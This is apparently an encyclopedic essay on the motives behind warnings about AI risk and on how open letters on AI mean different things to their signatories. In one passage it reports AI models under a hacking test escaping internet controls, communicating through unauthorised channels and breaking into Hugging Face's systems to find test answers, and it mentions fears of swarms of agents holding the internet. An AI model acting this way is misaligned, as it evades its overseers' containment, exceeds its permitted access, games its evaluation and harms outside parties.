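# Motives Behind Warnings About AI Risk, and What the Same Warning Means to Different Speakers

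## Who warns about AI, and what is meant by a motive

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence. It includes present harms, which AI already causes or contributes to through surveillance, discrimination, job loss and war, and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Researchers, executives, campaigners and politicians have all warned about AI risk, often in nearly the same words, and listeners have long asked what motivates them. Some suspect a sales pitch or an ideology, and others suspect an attempt to write the rules that competitors will have to follow. People who play down the risk also face suspicion. In one week of September 2026, a departing researcher, three chief executives and the president of the United States became involved in this argument.

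### The week of 8 September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic (the maker of Claude), announced on X that he was resigning. He said he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), and that the two firms "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon denied that the fears in his posts were a "marketing stunt". *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he left two months before his stock options would have vested.

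Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). On Wednesday, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

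In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories had already asked for something milder in a signed statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Reece (2026) quoted its central line, that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adopted the phrase on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models, must improve those models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He gave two reasons for coming to this view.

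The first was speed. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He thought this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

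The second was an accident at a competitor. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and exchanged information through unauthorised channels. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store AI models and code, largely to find answers to the test.

OpenAI first described this as an "unprecedented cyber incident", Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. A month later, the company called it a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried about the same misbehaviour in more capable systems. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such systems might take over the whole internet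 with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also refused to treat the episode as one company's failure, since similar though less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

The essay also explains why Amodei had not said this before. He thinks the pause people proposed in 2023 made little sense then because nobody could have used the extra time well. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the behaviour that researchers need to study, and he argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

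His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone and at once.
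2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei was explicit that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. On that point he asked for less than Senator Sanders did.

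Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both agreed within hours. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks and that his company would give evaluators the same kind of access (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). News coverage linked the essay to the resignation from the start. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, noted on the same day that the executives were speaking only days after Coxon.

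On Monday 14 September, President Donald Trump called the prospect of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" in a series of posts and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also described the opposition to AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. Stocks slipped that morning on the prospect of a slower build-out. The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on a podcast. Huang put him on speaker, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI.

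### The people who speak

The people involved that week represent most of the kinds of people who speak publicly about AI risk, though a few had been doing so for much longer.

Academic researchers who warn about AI include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks that current AI is built on. Company staff speak while still employed, as Hubinger did, or as they leave, as Coxon did. Executives such as Amodei and Altman speak for their firms as well as for themselves. Campaigners, such as the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, work to change policy or opinion. In 2023 the institute published an open letter to call for a pause on giant AI experiments.

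Critics concerned with present harms often object to the other warnings. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk had again drawn attention away from present dangers. She pointed out that armies already use AI systems to kill people.

Politicians and officials have varied concerns. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports Trump's dismissal alongside two warnings from the same days. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, spoke of "unprecedented risks" and urged countries and companies to rein in the technology. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that AI endangered China's national security, and singled out the hacking abilities of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Investors have a financial stake in the outcome. The venture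 capitalist David Sacks blamed the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

These labels describe positions, and one person can hold several. Sacks also co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology. Shoker has been company staff and is now a fellow at a university laboratory. Coxon moved from one position to another. A person's job is also often a poor guide to what they will say about AI risk. Amodei and Huang both run companies that profit from AI, and they disagreed in public about whether it is dangerous. So did Sanders and Trump, who both hold elected office.

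### Three factions, as they looked in 2023

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made an early attempt to sort the speakers by outlook instead. They proposed that a listener could infer a speaker's motives from their language, because the camps use different words for the danger. One camp talks about safety, another about ethics or integrity, and others about security or economics.

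Schneier and Sanders called the first faction, those who warn of existential risk, the doomsayers, and placed Hinton and Bengio among them. They granted that the doomsayers are sincere. They thought the group was driven by researchers' investment in the idea that their creations have no limits, and by long-termism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the far future, which they associated with Musk and other wealthy technologists.

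The reformers care about present harms such as racist policing, hiring software that marks down women's résumés, and traumatic, badly paid work for AI companies. Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's AI ethics team, is one of them. On this account, Google dismissed her for pointing out the risks of ever-larger language models. Schneier and Sanders attributed the reformers' concern to knowing how it feels to be harmed by an algorithm.

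The warriors talk about terrorists, criminals and an arms race with China. Some have genuine worries about national security, the two wrote, and others have "a simple motivation: money". They put Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in the second group, because both were asking for regulations that would be expensive to comply with and so would tend to protect the leading companies.

Parts of this scheme still apply. Shoker's complaint in 2026 is nearly the same as the reformers' in 2023. But several parts of the scheme fit the events of September poorly.

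Altman is the clearest example of a speaker who doesn't fit a single category. In 2023 he sided with those who invoked competition and security. In September 2026 he endorsed a warning about losing control of AI and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Amodei used two of the vocabularies at once, warning about swarms of uncontrolled agents while promising that coordinated pacing would preserve the United States' lead.

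Schneier and Sanders could describe the doomsayers as preoccupied with the far-off future, but Amodei was writing about the next six to twelve months and citing an event from July. Timing therefore also separates the two camps less neatly than it did, though this does not make an existential catastrophe a present harm.

The scheme also has no faction for people who think the danger is mostly imaginary. Trump talks about China as a warrior would, but the warriors of 2023 warned that AI is dangerous in the wrong hands, whereas Trump calls the danger of AI taking over a hoax. The scheme has no separate faction for employees who contradict their own employers either, although such employees set off the events of September.

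A further difficulty is that Schneier and Sanders openly agree with the reformers on present harms, and they also attribute the best motives to them. They credit the reformers with insight and solidarity, but attribute ideology to the doomsayers and greed to many of the warriors. In the title, they accuse all three groups of craving power. These are imputed motives, meaning motives that other people attribute to a speaker. They may be accurate, but the typology is itself an argument in the debate it describes, and a reader should treat it as one.

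### Five questions that get mixed up

People in disputes like this one tend to mix up five separate questions about a speaker and a claim. Changing one detail of a single case at a time helps to distinguish them.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher at a frontier AI company posts that models like her employer's could escape human control within a year. The claim is true, and she believes it. She posts it because she wants legislators to act, even though her shares in the company would lose value if they did. A senator reads the post and calls a hearing.

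1. *What she believes.* Suppose she privately thinks the danger tiny, and wants legislators to restrain the company because she expects its products to destroy jobs. The shares, the hearing and the actual danger stay as they were. She is now insincere and right.
2. *Why she speaks.* This is her motive: the reason that moves her to speak, whether or not she states it or is aware of it. Suppose she believes every word, but posts because a friend has just resigned and she does not want him to stand alone. Nobody reading the post could tell the difference.
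3. *What she stands to gain or lose.* This is her interest: what would happen to her if people believed the claim, whatever her motive. Suppose she sold the shares last year and bought into a firm that tests AI models for safety. A loss has turned into a likely profit, and she still believes the same thing and speaks for the same reason.
4. *What the post does.* Suppose no senator notices it, but an investor does, and concludes that a product this dangerous must be worth a great deal. She intended nothing of the kind.
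5. *Whether the claim is true.* Suppose the models turn out to be easy to contain. She was sincere, she had money to lose, and she was wrong.

Whether a speaker believes a warning and why they give it are not entirely separate questions, since someone who does not believe a warning cannot be giving it to share a belief. A forecast can also be hard to check, because a warning may prevent what it predicts. If companies slow down in response to Amodei's essay, the botnet he feared may never appear. Its absence would not show that he was wrong in September, because his claim was about what could happen if AI grew more capable without guardrails.

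Still, real arguments are clearer when people keep the questions separate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, and agreed that a race driven by commercial incentives makes serious harm more likely. He objected anyway, because Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he did not think the AI industry should police itself. His criticism is about interest and who should have authority, so it would stand even if Amodei were both sincere and correct about the danger.

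Coxon's case shows that the effect of a warning can be separate from the speaker's reason for giving it. According to the Associated Press's account in ABC News, he called for a pause. The companies he had criticised then saw his post as an opportunity to draw attention to their own safety efforts, just when they needed fresh capital. If that reading is right, a listener can learn something from it about the companies, but nothing about why Coxon quit.

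Sometimes there is evidence for a claim that does not depend on who makes it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its part. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated how the models had behaved and published their own report. A reader can therefore accept that the incident happened without forming an opinion of Amodei. The forecast of a botnet within a year cannot be checked against log files, so a listener has more reason to care who is making it.

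### Motives as answers

Interests and effects often leave public traces, such as share registers, votes and market prices, but beliefs and motives don't leave them directly. The public hears about motives through the reasons that speakers give for themselves and the reasons that others attribute to them.

In 1940 the American sociologist C. Wright Mills proposed studying how people talk about their motives as a subject in its own right. People usually explain their actions only when somebody challenges them or when they expect a challenge, and the explanation works if the challenger accepts it. A stated motive is therefore an answer to a question, and the speaker has to choose from the reasons that a particular audience will recognise as good ones. Mills called such a stock of reasons a vocabulary of motive. The dictionary entry *vocabularies of motive* credits the underlying concept to the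 literary critic Kenneth Burke and contrasts Mills's approach with Freud's, since Mills was interested in how people in a given setting talk about their reasons and was not looking for inner drives.

Amodei's essay opens with the diseases AI might cure, his father's death from an illness that became curable a few years later, and his own early cancer. He turns to the danger only afterwards. People are likely to ask why a man would build a technology he calls dangerous, and Amodei answers them in advance. Later he lists the motives that critics attribute to his company when it talks about risk: hype, "doomerism", and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. Coxon was likewise responding to an existing suspicion when he denied a "marketing stunt".

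Different audiences also accept different reasons. Amodei told the general public that Anthropic had tried to put prudence ahead of profit. Around the same time, as Karpf pointed out, the company was boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to go public. An investor who asks why Anthropic exists wants to hear about that market, but a worried citizen does not. Both answers can be honest, since a person may well have both reasons and give each audience the one that suits it.

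Critics also draw on a shared stock of explanations, such as "fearmongering", "conspiracy" and "marketing". Audiences already know these explanations, so they are easy to use and believe, whether or not anyone has looked into the particular speaker. Mills differs here from Schneier and Sanders, who treated a faction's vocabulary as a code that hid its real motive. In Mills's view, the vocabulary is itself a social fact, and it is worth explaining why these reasons satisfy these listeners at this moment.

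A reason can be conventional and also be the speaker's own. *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991) traces sociology's neglect of motive to scholars who stopped asking what an action meant to the person doing it and studied motive talk instead, usually citing Mills as their justification. When Coxon said that he left because the companies were gambling with people's lives, he used words that millions of readers were ready to accept. He may also simply have been reporting why he left, and the words alone are not enough to establish whether he was.

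## How one warning comes to mean different things

Coxon wrote his own posts, but people who sign an open letter put their names to someone else's words, and the public tends to assume they all think the same thing. Three open texts have shaped the argument about AI risk since 2023. Many signatories have explained why they signed, and their reasons differ a great deal.

### The pause letter of 2023

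On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The institute's staff had drafted the text with advice from Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations. The remaining signatories heard of the letter only when they received a request to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). More than 50,000 people signed within two months, but the public heard the views of only a few, such as Musk and the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark.

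For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote to the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find. They also wrote to nearly every early signatory at MIT, because a message from another MIT address was likely to get through. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. They admitted to a tiny sample and "unabashed sampling bias". The sample excluded anyone who had refused to sign and overrepresented MIT, Tegmark's own university. People with a complicated story may also have been keener to reply. The study therefore can't be used to estimate what share of the 50,000 signatories had doubts. But the interviews are good evidence of how much two signatories might differ, since the interviewees checked and approved what the students wrote about them.

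Almost none of these signatories had much hope that the letter would bring about a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that any signatory expected one. Most of the group also did not accept the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line."

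Vardi saw the letter as the first time that many technology leaders, some from industry, had publicly said AI was too important to leave to the free market. He seems to have valued being seen alongside them and tolerated the letter's wording. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, took a less drastic view. He said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that he had weighed it up and found the sentiment close enough to his own.

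All of them thought that companies were developing AI too fast. They disagreed about who most needed to hear it.

Some were thinking about competition among developers. A company that slows down alone falls behind the others, and Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan doubted that the companies trusted one another enough to stop together. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter might give a cautious company "some cover". Perilli thought this naive, and said that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build an AI as capable as a human would not let a group of ethicists get in their way.

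Others wanted to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. John Edwards of Aston Business School expected little from governments, which he thought understood technology mainly as a source of tax. Phillip Isola of MIT was encouraged by how quickly Washington was moving but said it would "probably mess it up".

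The public was the third audience. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, would have been content if the letter drew attention to the risks, even without a moratorium. James Koppel, who worries most about existential risk, would do a lot to persuade one person to take it more seriously. Few of these signatories had a pause as their goal, so critics who say the letter failed because no pause followed have a fair point but are judging it by a different goal.

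The worries behind the signatures varied at least as much. Nearly everyone started from the fact that nobody, including developers, can explain in detail why a large model produces a given output. Winfield called this bad engineering. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), pointed out that civil engineers don't build a new type of bridge and let the public try it. Camilo Rojas, also at MIT, was uneasy about chatbots sold as "coaches", because people form strong bonds with a coach. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails, Rosman foresaw fake kidnappings using cloned voices, and Isola was most afraid of use in war.

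Most interviewees brought up job losses. Winfield was angry about the treatment of Kenyan content moderators, who watch disturbing material for hours a day for low pay and without psychological support. Reiner thought a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest states. Hardly anyone mentioned the environment, though Winfield complained that a Go-playing program needs 50 kilowatts for a game that a human can play on the energy from an egg sandwich.

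Perilli and Koppel did not agree on the remedy in the letter's title. Perilli wanted outsiders to be able to inspect the training data and methods, but he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. Koppel thought nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4, because he considered even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity too high. Both signed, though the remedy went further than Perilli wanted and not as far as Koppel wanted, and the list of signatures does not show this difference.

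Some people did sign because they agreed with the text. In *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter*, O'Callahan (2023), a Google engineer speaking for himself, endorsed both the letter's content and its proposed measures. He also listed reasons that had not moved him, including admiration for Musk and a wish to build hype or help one company against another, evidently because he expected readers to suspect him of these. He thought that fears of extinction, mass unemployment and malicious users each justified slowing down, so he saw no need for supporters to settle on one.

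### One sentence on extinction, and a call for prohibition

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It had 22 words and hundreds of initial signatories, as Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023) noted. The most surprising signatory was Sam Altman, whom Meyer (2023) named in the headline *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed. None of the three had signed the pause letter, which would have committed them to stopping their own work, whereas the extinction statement did not commit them to any particular action.

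Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he refused to sign the pause letter but was happy to sign the sentence. He complains that for years afterwards opponents used the letter against anybody who worried about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted that pause. If he is right, the public attributed the letter's demand even to people who had refused to sign it.

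The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. At one count it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. A short preamble lists possible worries, from economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control to threats to national security and human extinction.

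The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, evangelical leaders, economists and artists (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*).

Bannon, who worked in the White House in Trump's first term, has objected to AI for more than one reason. He has warned his podcast audience about job losses, and he has described transhumanism, the project of improving or replacing human nature with technology, as a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit. Joe Allen, who has written a book on transhumanism, told Salon (*Summoning the demon*, 2025) that Bannon was speaking figuratively when he called technology billionaires the four horsemen of the apocalypse, but meant the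 remark about blasphemy far more literally. Some months after that remark, in May 2026, Bannon signed a letter urging Trump to make companies submit their most powerful models for government approval, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The letter objects to "unelected elites" who experiment on the public, and the passages Axios published contain no theological argument.

Beck gave his reasons on air in *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*. He said that losing control of the technology would be the end of humanity, and that people who let AI make their decisions would end up as its slaves. AI had to remain a tool, with people as its master. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI and also signed, uses almost the same image of tool and master but bases it on the doctrine of the soul. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he says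 that wisdom and moral reasoning belong to the soul, and that confusing them with data processing is "a grave spiritual and ontological error". Evidence that a system is safe would partly reassure Beck, but it could not remove Benanti's objection to treating the machine as wise.

Religious signatories also disagree among themselves. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wants tools that cure diseases and opposes autonomous machines that nobody can control. He calls superintelligence immoral as well as dangerous and unnecessary. TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* quotes an open letter that Moore and the Reverend Samuel Rodriguez addressed to the president, a political ally. The letter contains nearly the same sentence about tools and machines that Moore used for the petition. Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, gives more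 weight to AI's potential to relieve suffering, which he thinks a careless race would put at risk. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026), Kim calls for a "pro-human worldview" to direct the technology towards moral ends.

The institute also collected secular reasons in its launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which its website now dates to March 2026. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, speaks of human rights, inequality and dignity. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asks whether AI also needs to "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, and says that this is what the companies mean by superintelligence. By that definition, what the statement would prohibit is largely on sale already. Stuart Russell says that the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense" and merely requires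 adequate safety measures, although the statement he signed calls for a "prohibition".

The organisers used two definitions of superintelligence. In the announcement, they defined it as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, and in the preamble to the statement, as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at *essentially all* cognitive tasks. A machine might meet the first standard years before the second, so when the prohibition begins could depend on which definition applies.

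The meaning of a statistic changed in much the same way. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark told the press that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence, and told Beck's listeners that fewer than 5% wanted one. He was in effect counting people who had no opinion, or who wanted a fast race with some rules, as opponents of racing.

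### Why vague texts attract so many different people

In 1989, the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer coined the term *boundary object* for something that lets people work together without agreeing. Each group can adapt it to its own needs, but all of them still recognise it as the same thing. Star and Griesemer were studying the early years of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director wanted data for a theory of evolution, its patron wanted to preserve a record of vanishing wildlife, and trappers wanted payment for their animals. Maps of California served as a boundary object for them all. The amateur collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but the outline of the state was the same on both.

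An open letter gives a warning in general terms, and each signatory interprets it according to their own concerns. Benanti relates it to the soul, Bannon to elites and Gordon-Levitt to advertising.

A vaguer warning, one that makes fewer claims, can attract more signatures but reveals less about what each signer thinks. Suppose that 80 in 100 people accept any given claim about AI, that their opinions on different claims are independent, and that they sign a text only if they accept every claim in it. A text with one claim gets 80 signatures, while a text with six gets about 26, because 0.8 to the sixth power is about 0.26. But each of those 26 signers has revealed six opinions instead of one.

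A list of reasons has the opposite effect, because a signatory needs only one of them. The preamble to the 2025 statement lists about eight worries. If each independently gave a fifth of the public a reason to sign, about 83% of people would have at least one reason. A listener who learned that someone had signed could raise their estimate of the chance that this person feared extinction from 20% to only 24%.

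People's opinions are not independent, and Vardi shows that signatories are not so strict. A long text therefore loses fewer names than it would under those assumptions, and also reveals less about the people who sign. The totals are a poor test of the theory. The pause letter was fairly specific and still collected 50,000 names in two months, while the sentence on extinction started with hundreds because its organisers wanted well-known people. The difference is clearer in who signed. Three heads of frontier companies signed the sentence on extinction, but none of them signed the pause letter.

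People disagreed in 2025 about whether vagueness is a fault. In the exchange that thezvi records, the policy analyst Dean Ball called the superintelligence statement counterproductive. He argued that any workable version of it "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it worldwide would take a body with dangerous powers. The writer Scott Alexander replied that people first need to find out that others share their concern, and can make plans afterwards. Tegmark said that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour was far easier to restrict.

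Ball also said that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. The condition "until it is safe" bothered him because he could not see how research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the drafters included the condition to win over people like Ball.

Alexander is right that a vague statement can show that many people oppose something, but it can't show what they would support, which is what Ball's question about enforcement concerns. Star complained in 2010 that scholars had begun to call anything with several meanings a boundary object. She had meant things that groups keep using in shared work, adapting them for their own purposes and then bringing them back to that work. A petition that people sign once and forget hardly qualifies. The declaration that Bannon, progressives,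 trade unions and faith groups issued together in March 2026 comes closer to what she meant. It has 34 principles under five themes, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), so we can learn more from a signature on it about what the signer supports.

Single words can be boundary objects too. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as systems that misclassify things because their data contain errors. The search left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, so the review understates that side of the field. Even so, an engineer and a campaigner who both say they work on "AI safety" may have little in common. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that equating the term with existential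 risk could turn people who doubt that risk against safety measures in general.

### The four parts of a frame

The political scientist Robert Entman wrote in 1993 that people frame an issue by selecting some aspects of it and making them more prominent, which promotes up to four things: a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. His example was the Cold War, when American officials and journalists often presented a foreign civil war as a problem caused by communist rebels, condemned the rebels' aggression and offered American support for the other side as the remedy. A frame need not contain all four parts, and listeners often supply the missing ones themselves.

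The table shows how five people in 2026 used or answered the claim that "AI could kill us all, so development must slow", or a similar claim. Several of the moral judgments, along with Shoker's remedy, are inferences from what the speakers said.

| Speaker | Problem | Cause | Moral judgment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Superhuman systems that can hack anything and gain real power | AI companies that race to beat each other | They are gambling with other people's lives | A pause; AI researchers should rethink their work |
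| Amodei | AI that improves faster than people can learn to control it | AI that helps to build its successors, with companies moving too fast | Prudence comes before speed, but the benefits are worth reaching | Outside evaluators and agreed limits on pace, without a halt |
| Bannon | Lost jobs, and AI that could help to make bioweapons or attack infrastructure | Unaccountable elites who experiment on the public | The American people come first | Compulsory testing and government approval before release |
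| Shoker | Armies that already use AI to kill people | Talk of existential risk, which draws attention away from this | People in danger now deserve attention now | More attention to present uses |
| Trump | The alarm itself, a "hoax" | A conspiracy against AI and data centres | The opposition is "sick" and pleases only China | A strong and smart president as the only guardrail |

Coxon, Amodei and Bannon could all sign the sentence about extinction, but they disagree about the cause. Coxon blames the companies, so his warning implies that they are doing wrong and ought to stop. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) summarised his posts as saying that the companies were more intent on beating each other than on acting responsibly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) also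 attributes to him the forecast of systems that can "hack anything".

Amodei tends to describe a mismatch of speeds between AI and politics. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared their meeting to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a sentient tree who needs a whole day to say hello. Nobody in that scene is to blame, and the natural remedy is to help the slower side catch up. Bannon objects to private companies making the decisions at all, so he wants the government to have the last word even over a careful company.

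Shoker and Trump both resist the warning, for opposite reasons. She thinks AI is already killing people and that those who give the warning are looking for the danger in the wrong place. He considers the warning itself the problem and blames the people who give it.

Listeners can also disagree about which parts a frame contains. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Forlini (2026), in *But he fails to answer the most essential question*, objected that he had not explained what "we" are supposed to do. Yet Coxon had called for a pause and asked other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). An AI researcher who read his posts could act on them by resigning. A newspaper reader had no such job to leave and could reasonably feel that Coxon had described a problem without saying what to do about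 it.

Professionals inside the industry rely on frames as well. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and used computers to analyse millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that frames helped people keep up with the news, explain AI to colleagues and family, assign responsibility and trade off goals. They identified three main debates, one of which was whether to slow down or speed up. They also warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people fall back on frames they already have. Amodei's proposal to slow down without stopping seems vulnerable to this. Many readers already had frames for calls to pause and for advertising, and those in a hurry can take his proposal for either.

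### Builders and bystanders

Two people can agree on all four parts of a frame and still fear the same event differently. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann offered one explanation in a 1991 book that distinguished risk from *danger*. A possible harm is a risk to people who trace it to their own decision, and a danger to people who trace it to something outside themselves. This sense of "risk" is narrower than the ordinary one in "AI risk". If a driver overtakes on a blind bend, the same possible crash is a risk to the driver and a danger to the family coming the other way.

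People who decide can compare the possible harm with whatever they hope to gain. They also learn that doing nothing is a decision. Luhmann's example was that once umbrellas exist, anyone who leaves theirs at home risks getting wet. Amodei reasons like this when he mentions his father's death. If AI can speed up medicine, delaying it also harms people, so he cannot avoid risk by stopping.

A bystander has made no such decision and is more likely to ask who did, and by what right. Tegmark raised this question when he asked Beck's audience who had consulted the average listener about merging with machines. Suppose a builder and a bystander both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. The builder may think this tolerable given the possible cures, while the bystander may think it outrageous that somebody else is taking the risk for her. Better forecasts would not settle their disagreement, because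 they already agree on the odds. In the 2025 statement, the demand for scientific consensus addresses the builder's concern with how large the risk is, and the demand for public buy-in addresses the bystander's concern with who may take it.

The distinction is hard to apply because builders often describe their own decisions as something that happens to them. Struckman and Kupiec open their study with Moloch, the monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", who stands for pressures that make people act in ways they never chose. Several signatories likewise attributed AI companies' behaviour to competition and mutual distrust. To each company, the others' decisions are an outside force. An executive who says "if we stop, they will carry on" is speaking of a danger, even while helping to create it. This is compatible with Luhmann's distinction, which depends on where people place the cause, but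 it means a listener cannot tell from a speaker's job title alone whether the speaker is describing a risk or a danger.

Bystanders can also become decision-makers. Once Senator Sanders has introduced a bill to pause AI development, a legislator who votes against it takes a risk in Luhmann's sense. A person's position does not determine how frightened they are. Hubinger and Huang both help to build AI, but only Hubinger is alarmed.

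Extinction makes it even harder to separate the people who take a risk from the people exposed to it. After an ordinary industrial accident, the company that took the risk can compensate the neighbours it endangered, and the two sides can dispute the amount in court. If everybody dies, including the builders, nobody is left to pay or be paid. Builders can truthfully say that they face the same danger as bystanders, but only the builders chose to take the risk.

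People can change their minds about where a harm came from. Yu-Ting Kuo, a retired Microsoft vice-president, had not signed the pause letter but agreed to talk to Struckman and Kupiec. In 2015 Microsoft had published one of the first open-source facial recognition systems, and his team was excited to make it available to everyone. Kuo used to say that technology was neutral and that there were good actors and bad ones. Government agencies later used such technology to harm citizens, which his team had not foreseen. He told the students that neutrality had been his "excuse" and he regretted it.

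## What shapes the warnings of researchers and campaigners

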